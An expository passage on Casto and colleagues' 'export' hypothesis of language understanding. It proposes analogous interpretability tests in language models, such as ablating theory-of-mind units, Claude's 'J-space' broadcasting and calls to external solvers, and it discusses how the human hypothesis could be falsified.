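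Casto and colleagues set out what would count as good evidence of export in people. The receiving region should have a specific function, since activity in a region with many functions could have many explanations. Researchers should locate the region separately in each person. It should respond to language above its resting level, ideally about as strongly as it responds to pictures or other material it specialises in. The evidence would be much weaker if the region's activity fell below resting level for all stories, but fell less for stories about places than for stories about people. Even strong activity wouldn't guarantee deep understanding, because someone can try to picture a confusing description and fail.

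For an equivalent test in a model, researchers could first show it wordless films, some in which a character holds a false belief and others of purely physical events, and find the units that respond more to the beliefs. They would then check whether the same units respond about as strongly to written stories. Finally, they would switch those units off. If the model still wrote fluently and could paraphrase the stories, but could no longer predict where a character would look for her keys, its understanding of beliefs would depend on something beyond its handling of language. As a control, they would switch off equally active units in the same layers.

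Existing localizer studies fall short of this because they mostly used written stories to find theory-of-mind units, so the selected units might only respond to words about beliefs. The model's design also matters. In LLaVA, for example, text never reaches the separate vision model, so only the layers that process both text and images could receive a written description. But if those layers responded to both films and stories, the model might have converted the film into something like language, which is the reverse of export.

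Claude's J-space partly resembles what Casto and colleagues call broadcasting, in which the language network sends content to every other system and each may or may not use it. (The alternative, routing, sends content only to the most suitable system.) When Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's content, Claude remained fluent but failed two-step questions. A single concept in the J-space could also serve several tasks. But the directions in the J-space correspond to words, and nobody has found separate systems in Claude that receive the content and also work without language.

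Export is easier to see when a model writes a program and passes it to a physics simulator or a logic solver. Casto and colleagues regard language models with such additions as the closest parallel to the brain's architecture. A successful call to a solver shows that content left the language model in a usable form, but a person can type a sum into a calculator without understanding the problem. To show understanding, the model would need to use the result to revise its account of the situation, for instance by changing its description of a glass falling from a table after the simulator shows that the table is too low for the glass to break.

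The hypothesis about people could also be wrong. Casto and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Dravida and colleagues that found people can understand descriptions of motion without activating the brain's visual motion areas. If people also answered demanding questions about beliefs, places and objects while the matching systems stayed inactive, deep understanding would not depend on export. The hypothesis would have much stronger support than activation alone provides if disrupting one of these systems impaired understanding of its subject matter but left grammar and paraphrase intact. Both tests need an independent measure of how deeply someone understands a text. Without one, researchers could dismiss any successful answer as shallow whenever the expected brain areas did not respond.
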